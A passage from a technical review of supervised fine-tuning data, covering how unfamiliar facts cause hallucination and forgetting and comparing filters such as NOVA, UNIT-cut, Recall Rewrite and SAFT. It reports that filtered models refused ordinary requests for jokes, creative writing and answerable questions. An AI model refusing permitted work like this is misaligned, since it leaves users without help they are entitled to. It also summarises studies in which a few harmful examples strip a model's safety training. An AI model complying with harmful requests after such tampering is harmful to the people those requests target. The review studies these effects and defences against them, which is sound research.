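Freezing means leaving some of a model's parameters unchanged during training. The model's attention layers carry information from one word to another, while its feed-forward layers process each word separately and hold much of its factual knowledge. When everything except the attention layers was frozen, the small model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts.

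The other is self-distillation, which lets the model learn new facts but penalises changes in its other predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format. They saved a frozen copy, called the teacher, and continued training the model on the mixed set with a second term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

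Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-word loss, and $L_{\text{distill}}$ grows as the model's next-word probabilities move away from the teacher's. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. A higher weight protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones.

| Training method (1.5-billion-parameter model) | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
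| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary SFT without the Unknown facts | Not applicable | 95.8% |

Self-distillation left accuracy only about 2 points below its 93% peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Leaving out the Unknown facts protected old knowledge best, but the model learned nothing new. Freezing was less reliable on larger models. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention layers no longer protected old knowledge, and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single component of those layers.

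Limiting how much the parameters themselves could change worked much less well. LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters, reached 83.4% at best.

Changing the order of the data can also help. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and put a small number of known facts at the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together gave worse results. The method still requires some facts that the model knows, but it doesn't require checking the whole training set. It also helped with types of fact that the known examples did not cover.

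### A test on ordinary instruction data

Sets of one-line facts are unlike most SFT data, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. A larger model picked out the examples that contained facts and turned those facts into short questions. The final test used 229 questions that the base model could answer reliably. Separately, the researchers used 200 instructions to measure how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers.

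| Training method | Preferred answers, epoch 4 | Factual accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary SFT reached 86.9% factual accuracy after three epochs, the highest in any run, then fell 7.4 points by the end of training. Self-distillation finished 1.7 points below that peak, and attention-only training finished 0.9 points below it. Compared with the base model, ordinary SFT lost only 2.6 points, or about six questions. It finished 13 to 15 questions behind the other two methods, which is a larger difference, but the test is still small.

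The run also shows that early stopping protects factual accuracy only if the developer measures it when deciding when to stop. Stopping ordinary SFT after epoch 3 would have given better factual accuracy than either alternative had at the end. But a developer relying on the judge's preferences would have chosen epoch 4, when factual accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%.

Kaplan and colleagues did not train a model on Alpaca with the unknown facts removed. Their experiment therefore supports their two methods but does not show how much of the loss came from unknown facts, or how much of it a filter would have prevented.

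### Three possible explanations

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why learning new facts damages old ones.

According to the imitation explanation, SFT trains the model to answer every question confidently, including questions on which it has no information, so it may learn a general habit of answering without knowledge. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's false answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in unfamiliar training examples. If those responses are "I don't know", the model can learn to give that response instead.

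Gekhman and colleagues also favoured imitation as the explanation. Training on unknown facts of one type, such as where places are, lowered accuracy on types absent from the training set, such as who founded a company. The location of one place seems unlikely to contradict the founder of an unrelated company, so they concluded that the model had probably learned a way of behaving. When they replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know", long training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered, although it declined to answer about four in ten.

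The capacity explanation is that a model has limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The interference explanation is that a model stores similar things in similar ways, so changing what it stores about one entity also changes what it stores about similar entities.

Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment in which these explanations predict different results. They taught the small Qwen model which country each invented place was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Apart from the names, the questions and countries were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

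Training on a million facts about places with realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million facts about places named with random identifiers cut it by no more than 4. This difference counts against two possible explanations. If the model were just learning to answer without knowledge, both sets of facts should do similar damage. If it were running out of room to store facts, the damage should grow with the number of facts, whatever the places were called.

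Partly realistic names had intermediate effects. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each name with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
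|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The type of answer made little difference. With a million facts, realistic place names caused losses of 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

### How interference could work

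Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each entity has a vector $k$, called its key, and each possible answer has a vector $u$. The memory combines them to give every answer a score, and the highest score wins. Suppose that the model takes one training step on a new entity $j$ whose answer is $a$. For an old entity $h$, the score of any answer $y$ then changes by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_j,\; k_h\rangle$$

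where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The first factor is the push towards the new answer. The second is the overlap between the two entities, and it determines how much of that push reaches the old fact.

Suppose that the score for Italy as Milan's country is 2 points above the score for Greece, and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 3 points. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, Greece also gains 2.1 points for Milan and overtakes Italy. If a random identifier has an overlap of only 0.1, Greece gains 0.3 points for Milan and Italy stays ahead. (These figures are invented, and they ignore any change in Italy's own score.)

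Real training makes many much smaller updates, whose effects add up. The theory predicts that a model loses a fact more easily when the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the next one, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts. It also suggests why self-distillation works better than restricting the parameters. The damage consists of changes in the scores of competing answers, and self-distillation penalises those changes directly. But the theory leaves out much of how a real model works, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which conditions do more damage, not how much.

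### How well the evidence separates the explanations

The results count most clearly against limited capacity as the cause of the damage in this experiment, because equal numbers of facts did very different amounts of harm. Capacity might still matter in other settings, since a million one-word facts may be far too few to fill a model of this size.

The case against imitation is weaker, because the results do not fit its simple form, in which any unknown fact encourages guessing everywhere, but they could fit a narrower one. A model could learn to guess only on questions resembling those in its training set. A question about "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks very different from one about Milan, so guessing on one might not spread to the other. This narrower form of imitation would also make realistic names more damaging.

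Imitation and interference may also explain different errors. The work on unfamiliar examples concerns questions the model could never answer, so it could only guess or decline. Kaplan and colleagues tested questions the model used to answer correctly. The same model could lose known facts through interference and learn through imitation to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

Researchers also disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that after training on unknown facts, the model paid less attention to the name in a question, so its answer depended more on the surrounding words. Keeping the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the damage. The damage also spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19% on reworded tasks that shared most of their words with the training task, and by 6 to 7%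 on tasks with different wording, whether or not the meaning was the same.

Zucchet and colleagues found almost the opposite. Attention patterns in their models changed little as the models lost old facts, and the main effects also appeared in a tiny network with no attention, so they concluded that the damage was mostly in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues' freezing results on the small model fit this conclusion better, since training only the feed-forward layers caused almost all of the damage. However, the experiments used different models and data, and both kinds of change could occur in a large model.

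It is also unclear whether the model has lost the old facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) points out that a model that fails a closed-book question may have lost the fact, may still recognise it but fail to produce it, or may give the right answer in a form that the grading misses. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the losses they measured may be failures of recall. The user gets a false answer whether the model has lost the fact or failed to recall it, but a fact still stored might be recoverable with a little more training. The benefit of adding known facts at the end of training is consistent with this.

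### What this means for scraped data

Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from short questions with one correct answer. Real answers mix facts with explanations and opinions, and a single paragraph may contain both known and unknown facts. Becker and colleagues cite controlled studies that found the same kind of harm in long answers and instruction data, so the effect is probably not an artefact of the question format. The size of the effect in ordinary training sets is much less certain.

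Scraped data probably resemble the realistic names more than the random identifiers. Web pages mention many obscure people, places and companies whose names look like those of famous ones, and interference was strongest for such names. However, developers often train for only a few epochs, which gives the model less time to fit unknown facts. Duplicates weaken that protection, because the model trains on a fact that appears ten times in the data ten times per epoch.

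If interference is the main cause, a filter might not need to remove every unknown fact. It could focus on those about entities that the model represents much like familiar ones. A developer can measure this similarity before training, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test such a filter. Any filter for real instruction data also has to find the individual facts inside long answers, which SliCK was not designed to do.

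## Filtering out what the model does not know

Two good long answers to the same question may share few words, so a filter for ordinary training data has to compare meanings. It can then drop whole examples that look unfamiliar to the model or remove only the unfamiliar claims from each answer.

### Scoring whole examples

NOVA, the filter that Si and colleagues built, drops whole examples. It works in five steps:

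1. The base model writes ten answers to the instruction, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ.
2. NOVA measures how spread out the ten answers are. It takes the model's internal representation of each answer, which is a long list of numbers, and calculates the entropy of the ten lists. The entropy is low when the answers are similar, as they should be if the model knows the subject.
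3. A small natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, groups the answers by meaning. Two answers mean the same thing if each follows from the other.
4. The NLI model compares the training answer with all ten sampled answers. NOVA assigns the training answer to the group in which the largest proportion of answers match it. The matching score is that group's share of the ten answers.
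5. NOVA divides the matching score by the spread to get a familiarity score. It ranks all the examples by familiarity and by a separate quality score, averages the two ranks and keeps the top 5%, or about 2,600 examples from Alpaca.

In symbols, if the chosen group contains $k_{\text{target}}$ of the $K$ sampled answers, the matching score is

$$F_{\text{res}} = \frac{k_{\text{target}}}{K}$$

Suppose a training answer gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. Of the model's ten answers, six are 1932, three are 1931 and one is 1930. The training answer matches six of the ten, so it scores 0.6. A training answer of 1931 would score 0.3, whichever date is correct, because the score measures agreement with the model, not truth.

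The rule for choosing a group is sensitive to mistakes by the NLI model. Suppose the NLI model fails to match one of the six 1932 answers and wrongly matches the single 1930 answer. The matching proportions are then 5/6 for the 1932 group and 1/1 for the 1930 group, so NOVA picks the 1930 group and the score drops from 0.6 to 0.1.

A bigger concern is that the familiarity score may partly measure how open-ended a question is. In Si and colleagues' illustration, the most familiar example in Alpaca asks for the opposite of "assured", and the least familiar asks for five songs for a summer party. Ten lists of party songs will differ even if the model knows a lot about music. When quality was also included, the lowest-ranked example was general advice on impressing a customer, which contains no obscure facts.

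### How much of the gain comes from familiarity

Si and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on the full Alpaca set, on Alpaca-GPT4 and on 5% selections from each. They compared NOVA with three other filters. IFD keeps examples whose answers remain hard to predict even with the question. CaR scores quality and picks from different clusters of examples to keep variety. Nuggets puts each example in the prompt as a solved example and keeps those that most improve a model's results on other tasks. None of the three checks whether the model knows the facts in an answer.

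| Training data | Biography FActScore, Alpaca | Biography FActScore, Alpaca-GPT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 42.4 | 41.9 |
| IFD, 5% | 48.1 | 46.7 |
| CaR, 5% | 47.9 | 46.9 |
| Nuggets, 5% | 48.2 | 47.2 |
| NOVA, 5% | 50.3 | 50.5 |

Neither refusals nor a drop in the number of facts explains the gains. Every model attempted all 500 biographies, and NOVA's averaged 17.9 facts each, compared with 17.1 for the model trained on the full Alpaca set.

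But filters that ignore familiarity achieved most of the same improvement. On Alpaca, NOVA gained 7.9 points over the full set and Nuggets gained 5.8. All four filters did worse when they kept more data. At 15% of Alpaca, NOVA's score fell to 45.9 and IFD's fell to 42.2, which is slightly below the full set's score.

Training on fewer examples might be enough to produce much of this. With 16 examples per update and three epochs, the full Alpaca set takes about 9,750 updates and a 5% selection takes about 490. Training on a random 5% would show how much the smaller size matters, but neither the main results nor the appendices include this comparison, so we cannot say how many of the 7.9 points come from choosing familiar examples.

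Two other tests by Si and colleagues suggest that familiarity does matter. When they chose 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 by quality score alone, the model scored 43.7, only 1.8 points above the full set. When they turned off the randomness in sampling, all ten answers were identical, so their spread carried no information, and NOVA scored 43.6. If a small training set were enough, both scores should have been close to 50. But neither selection was random, and if quality scores do favour unfamiliar facts, a random 5% would do better than 43.7.

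Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers with plenty of specialised detail. Without filtering, 56.5% of the claims in the model's biographies were true after training on 10% of the data, but only 50.2% were true after training on all of it. When they first removed the claims the model was unsure of, truthfulness rose as they added data. Training set size alone would not produce that reversal, which suggests that the unfamiliar claims caused the decline.

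Selecting Alpaca-GPT4 examples for familiarity alone produced the most accurate biographies, with a FActScore of 55.6. However, the model scored only 48.6 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. This may be because the most familiar examples are simple ones, such as one-word antonyms. The full NOVA method, which adds a quality score, raised the MT-Bench result to 64.6, about the same as training on the full dataset (64.3), but lowered the FActScore by about five points.

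NOVA also beat the full set on other base models, by 5.0 points on the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 8.8 on Qwen-2 and 7.2 on LLaMA-3-70B.

### A rerun on real user prompts

Alpaca's model-written instructions are a poor guide to logged conversations. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, ran NOVA on prompts from a cleaned version of LMSYS-Chat-1M, with new answers from the model DeepSeek-V3. They compared it with ordinary SFT on three factual tests:

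| Base model | Ordinary SFT, average score | NOVA, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.01 | 74.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.98 | 74.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.47 | 67.15 |

NOVA made almost no difference to the smallest model, helped Qwen3-8B slightly and clearly harmed Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model for which Si and colleagues reported large gains. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of following precise instructions also fell, from 45.8 to 36.6.

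This is an imperfect replication. Xu and colleagues were testing their own rival method, used a different quality model, and do not state what share of the data they kept. They also trained for one epoch instead of three, which leaves less damage for a filter to prevent. Two of their tests gave the model five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checked whether the output agreed with a reference text. None asked for long answers from memory, where NOVA had done best. Still, the results give reason to doubt that NOVA's gains carry over to other data and other kinds of hallucination.

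### Removing single claims

A training answer with 18 familiar claims and two unfamiliar ones is mostly useful, but NOVA can only keep or drop the whole answer. Becker and colleagues compared four methods that change the answer instead. They applied each to the same 3,468 examples from OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers.

*FLAME* (2024) replaces the training answer to any question that requires factual knowledge with an answer from the base model itself, on the assumption that a model's own answers contain only what it knows. But base models also make things up, and FLAME then trains the model on those inventions.

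*Evidence Rewrite* also starts from the base model's answer. It splits the answer into claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and has another model write a new answer from the claims that pass.

*UNIT-cut* keeps the original training answer but removes the claims about which the base model is least certain. The measure of uncertainty looks at each word of a claim and at the words the model might have written in its place. An NLI model sorts these alternatives into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that change the subject. Changes of subject do not count. For each word $x$ in a claim $C$,

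$$s(x) = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}, \qquad \text{uncertainty}(C) = 1 - \prod_{x \in C} s(x)$$

For example, a response might claim that a bridge opened in 1932. When the model reaches the year, it might give 30% probability to 1932, 20% to other years and 50% to words that aren't years, such as "spring". The score for "1932" is its share of the probability given to years, which is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If every other word in the claim scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.4. Wu and colleagues treat the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. Because that share is fixed, the method removes a quarter of the claims even if the model knows nearly all of them.

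*Recall Rewrite* tests knowledge more directly, by asking the base model questions. A second, stronger model writes five differently worded questions about each claim in the training answer, and the base model answers each question twice. Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that confirm the claim, and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

$$\#\{j : e_j \geq 1\} \geq 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \geq 1\} \leq 2$$

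At least two of the five questions must produce a confirming answer, and no more than two may produce a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

This procedure can remove claims that the model knows. One training answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of its ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, and it named the wrong one in three. The procedure allows at most two contradicted questions, so it removed the claim. In a less debatable case, an answer correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Recall Rewrite removed this true statement because the base model answered 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

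The reverse problem, keeping false claims, matters more for scraped data. If a web page repeats a popular myth and the base model has learned the same myth, the filter keeps the claim.

Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 (21%) of the 39,853 claims that depended on factual knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Running the stronger model cost about $44. At that rate, processing the whole Tulu 3 pool would cost roughly $12,000, plus the computing time for the base model's answers. This is far cheaper than human checking, but Becker and colleagues still think large training sets will need a cheaper method.

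They then fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and asked for 500 biographies:

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

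FLAME did not help. Evidence Rewrite made the answers more accurate but reduced the number of supported claims by more than a quarter. UNIT-cut has perhaps the most attractive result in the table, even though its FActScore is far below Recall Rewrite's. With UNIT-cut, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 6,100, while the model made almost the same number of supported claims and refused no more often than before.

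The methods differed less on WildHalu, a test that asks about a more varied set of 500 subjects, around half of which have no Wikipedia page. The share of supported claims was 76.6% with the original answers, 81.2% with UNIT-cut and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite.

Becker and colleagues also tried Recall Rewrite on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. The share of supported claims rose from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu, while refusals on biographies increased from 3 to 120.

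### Separating better answers from refusals

None of these comparisons includes a model trained on answers with random claims removed. Becker and colleagues ran a different control that is in some ways more informative. They trained Qwen 3 4B on three sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in the share of factual claims in the answers that the base model already knew.

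| Known claims in training answers | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

Without the full marks for refusals, the average FActScores are about 47, 37 and 38. The gap between the 100% and 50% models shrinks from 31 points to about 10, so credit for refusing accounted for roughly two thirds of the original gap.

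The share of supported claims excludes refusals, and the 100% model still scores 12 points higher on it. But this comparison is not quite fair, because a model that declines to write about obscure people is left with well-known ones, about whom any model makes fewer mistakes. We need to compare the models' answers about the same people.

Becker and colleagues report such a comparison for their main models, though not for this controlled test. The model trained on the original answers and the one trained with Recall Rewrite both wrote biographies of 248 people:

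| Average per biography, same 248 people | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 14.7 | 15.6 | 49% |
| Recall Rewrite | 10.3 | 8.0 | 56% |

On these people, Recall Rewrite improved accuracy by about 8 points. Over all the biographies the models wrote, the difference was 20 points (36.0% against 56.2%), so more than half of the improvement came from declining the harder subjects. The answers did get better, since false claims almost halved, but true claims fell by 30%. Declining harder subjects probably also inflates the 12-point gap in the controlled test.

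The 50% and 0% models are surprisingly alike. If every unknown claim did a little harm, the 50% model should fall about halfway between the other two. Perhaps a few hundred refusals teach a model to admit ignorance only if the rest of the data does not teach it the opposite. All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose other answers stuck to known facts refused often. If this explanation is right, a filter that leaves many unknown claims in the data may achieve very little.

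The test does not establish how many unknown claims are too many. In the original OASST1 answers, 79% of factual claims were already known to the model, so even the 50% set had a much larger share of unknown claims than real data. There are no results between 79% and 100%, the range a developer would want to know about. The training answers also got shorter as the share of known claims fell, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6, which might account for some of the difference.

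The number of refusals in the training data also has a large effect. When Becker and colleagues kept the same rule for removing claims but included 100 refusals instead of 302, refusals on biographies fell from 252 to 66, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. UNIT-cut had a slightly higher share, 45.1%, and produced far more supported claims (5,043 against 2,989). On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite still had a small lead over UNIT-cut, with 82.8% against 81.2%. So with fewer refusals in the training data, asking the model what it knows was not clearly better than measuring its uncertainty.

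### What the refusals cost

Refusing is the right response if the question has no answer. Becker and colleagues tested this with three sets of questions, each split equally between answerable and unanswerable ones. Their precision and recall figures allow us to calculate how often each model refused:

| Type of unanswerable question | Training data | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
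|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Original answers | 57% | 12% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% |
| Invented concept | Original answers | 44% | 12% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% |
| Real question with an invented noun | Original answers | 51% | 24% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the rate of false refusals on all three sets. On the false-premise questions, it added more false refusals than correct ones. Some of the false refusals may have been sensible, since this model can't necessarily answer every answerable question. But users would probably look for another model if this one didn't answer nearly half of a set of reasonable questions.

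Some of the false refusals come from faults in the rewritten data. In seven of the 302 cases, the stronger model wrote a refusal although it had no claims to remove. One of these refusals was a response to a simple logic puzzle: if all pizzas are food and I have eaten no food today, have I eaten any pizza? Nearly a third of the refusals replaced answers containing code, often when the answer had lost only one or two claims. The training data also included a refusal to tell a joke.

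The fine-tuned model learned the same habit. It refused 30 of 541 prompts on a test of following instructions, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals account for its entire drop on that test. On WildHalu, 8 of its 55 refusals concerned subjects on which the model trained on the original answers was at least 70% correct. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which that model made 21 claims, all true. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal when no claim was removed. This would be easy but would fix only a few of these cases.

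Filtering can make answers less useful even when the model does not refuse. When Wu and colleagues removed uncertain claims from the training data, GPT-4o rated their models' answers as less helpful. They had told GPT-4o to ignore correctness, so an invented detail counted as much as a true one. The loss would be smaller for a user who cares about accuracy.

### When the answer should come from a document

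All of these filters are meant to improve what a model says from memory, but they could make it worse at using a document the user supplies. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) argues that fine-tuning a model mostly on answers it already knows makes it rely more on memory and less on the supplied text. The paper's remedy is to add examples in which the text contradicts what the model remembers.

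*Does This Look Familiar to You?* (Park, 2025) gives this some support. Park trained a small classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar text using a model's internal representations, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately on equal numbers of familiar, unfamiliar and random examples, with the random examples as a control. On SQuAD 1.1, where the answer to each question is a phrase in the accompanying passage, the model scored 62.9 with familiar data, 71.3 with random data and 78.4 with unfamiliar data. The base model scored 72.7, so fine-tuning on familiar data lowered the score by 9.8 points.

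The gaps were much smaller on other tasks, and on one news-summary dataset unfamiliar data did worse than random data. SQuAD also measures how closely an answer overlaps with the correct phrase, not hallucination. By contrast, Si and colleagues found that NOVA's 5% selection from Alpaca raised scores on questions with supplied documents by about five points. Whether a familiarity filter helps or harms in this setting seems to depend on the data and the task.

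A more direct way to improve faithfulness is to remove training answers that their accompanying documents don't support. *Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) did this for ClimateGPT, a model that answers questions about climate change using retrieved passages. The original model made little use of those passages. They supported only 30% of the claims in its answers, compared with 25% when it answered without seeing them.

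The training data was a likely cause. For one group of examples, annotators had written answers and listed the web addresses of their sources. An automatic rule then picked the passage from those pages that seemed most relevant to each answer. In the open-ended examples in this group, the passages supported only 43% of the claims. Many of the other claims may well have been true, but the model was learning to add things that the passage did not contain.

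Thulke and colleagues retrained the model with different parts of the data left out:

| Training data for ClimateGPT 7B | Claims supported by the passages |
|---|---|
| Full set, about 78,000 examples | 30% |
| Without the 3,328 examples with automatically chosen passages | 57% |
| Also without 8,503 open-ended examples that had no passages | 58% |
| Without the 3,328 and also without 1,160 examples that stayed close to a supplied text | 49% |

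Removing about 4% of the data nearly doubled the share of supported claims. The experiment had no control that removed examples at random, but the smaller training set probably doesn't explain the improvement, because removing another 8,503 examples made almost no difference and removing 1,160 faithful ones made the model worse. The answers were nearly as long as before, averaging 19.2 claims instead of 21.1.

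The improvement is more certain than the exact percentages. GPT-4o checked the answers, and on a separate set labelled by experts, the same method caught only 30% of the answers the experts called unfaithful, though some of those labels were doubtful. With a different detector, the share of answers rated entirely faithful also rose, from 6% to 34%.

This problem is probably common in scraped data, where a program often has to guess which text belongs with which answer. It also needs a different filter, because Recall Rewrite would keep a claim that the model knows even if the passage does not mention it. Training on such claims led ClimateGPT to ignore its sources. Thulke and colleagues suggest that instead of deleting these examples, developers could search for passages that support each claim and train on the corrected pairs.

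## Openly harmful examples and filters that look for them

Filters that remove unfamiliar or unsupported claims would keep an answer that explains how to commit a crime if its content is familiar to the model and well supported by its source. Fine-tuning on answers that comply with harmful requests can teach a model to comply with such requests in general.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how few examples this takes. They fine-tuned two chat models that normally refuse harmful requests, then gave them 330 new harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of responses that received a 5:

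| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

For Llama 2, training on ten examples took only five updates. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

Later models are not much more resistant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found that 13 harmful examples, one for each of 13 types of harm, were enough to misalign Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B. Gemma 2 9B resisted all the supervised fine-tuning methods they tried, but not a method that trains on preferences between answers. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine attacks on 21 open models, some with added defences. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to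 1 while largely preserving the model's abilities. Some of these attacks change the model's internal signals directly, so no data filter could prevent them.

These are worst cases because Qi and colleagues' training sets contained only harmful examples, whereas scraped data contains far more ordinary examples than harmful ones.

### Finding harm in a model's internal representations

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tested a filter on mixed data. They drew 3,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset that labels each pair as harmful or harmless, and varied the harmful share from 10% to 30%. Their filter, SAFT, works in five steps:

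1. The model reads each example, and SAFT records its embedding, the internal representation in one of the model's layers.
2. SAFT subtracts the average embedding, so that each list shows how an example differs from a typical one.
3. It finds the direction along which the examples vary most.
4. It scores each example by how far it lies along that direction.
5. It removes every example that scores above a threshold, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest.

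If $z_i$ is the centred embedding of example $i$ and $v_1$ is the main direction, the score is

$$s_i = \langle z_i, v_1\rangle^2$$

Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the main direction is (0.8, 0.6). An example at (3, 1) scores (2.4 + 0.6)², or 9, and one at (0.5, −0.5) scores (0.4 − 0.3)², or 0.01. An example at (−3, −1) also scores 9, because squaring removes the sign. The filter therefore removes examples at both extremes, even if only one extreme is harmful.

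SAFT scores examples without using their labels, although Choi and colleagues used 100 separate labelled examples to set the threshold. The method relies on harmful examples lying further from the average than harmless ones. This is plausible for BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. In a scraped set that mixes program code, recipes and chat, the main direction might separate code from prose rather than harmful examples from harmless ones.

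Even on BeaverTails, detection was mediocre. When 30% of the data was harmful, SAFT caught 59% of the harmful examples, and only 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful. In a set of 3,000 examples, it would therefore catch about 530 of the 900 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 450 of the 2,100 harmless ones. Removing every flagged example would leave about 2,020, of which 18% would still be harmful.

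SAFT nevertheless reduced harm by more than random removal did. The next table gives the share of Llama-2-7B-chat's responses that a moderation model classed as harmful, averaged over three runs:

| Harmful share of training data | No filter | Random removal | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.2% | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 37.6% | 29.1% |
| 25% | 39.9% | 37.9% | 28.8% |
| 30% | 40.9% | 37.5% | 29.6% |

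The largest relative reduction was at 25% contamination, where the rate of harmful responses fell by 11.1 points, or 27.8%. Random removal lowered it by only 2.0 points, so most of the improvement came from SAFT's choice of which examples to remove. But more than a quarter of the responses were still harmful after SAFT filtering.

A perfect filter might not have done better than SAFT. When Choi and colleagues removed every example labelled harmful from the 30% mixture, the rate was 32.0%, slightly worse than SAFT's 29.6%. The two training sets were probably about the same size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. They suggest that some examples labelled harmless also weaken refusals, and that SAFT removed some of them.

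The filter had no visible effect on helpfulness, which Choi and colleagues measured by comparing answers to harmless questions with reference answers. At 25% contamination, the similarity score was 0.512 with SAFT and 0.506 without it. This is weak evidence, because the score was also nearly the same for a model trained on the 30% mixture (0.504) and one trained only on harmless examples (0.511). Choi and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests.

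Their test on dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset better reflects the situation of a developer with scraped data, because nobody knew what share of the 3,000 dialogues was harmful. Without a filter, 18.7% of responses were harmful, compared with 16.3% after random removal and 14.8% after SAFT. Random removal alone achieved more than 60% of SAFT's reduction.

Choi and colleagues also tested a content filter. They asked a language model whether each example was harmful to train on, and its answers were less accurate than random guesses. Moderation tools were also weak at the time. The three that Qi and colleagues tested flagged 17% to 27% of 100 harmful answers, although GPT-4 caught all 100 examples. Specialised classifiers have since improved. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), three of them flagged 91, 94 and 95 of 100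 openly harmful examples. For openly harmful text, a developer would now probably do better with one of these classifiers than with SAFT.

### Learning from a trusted safe set

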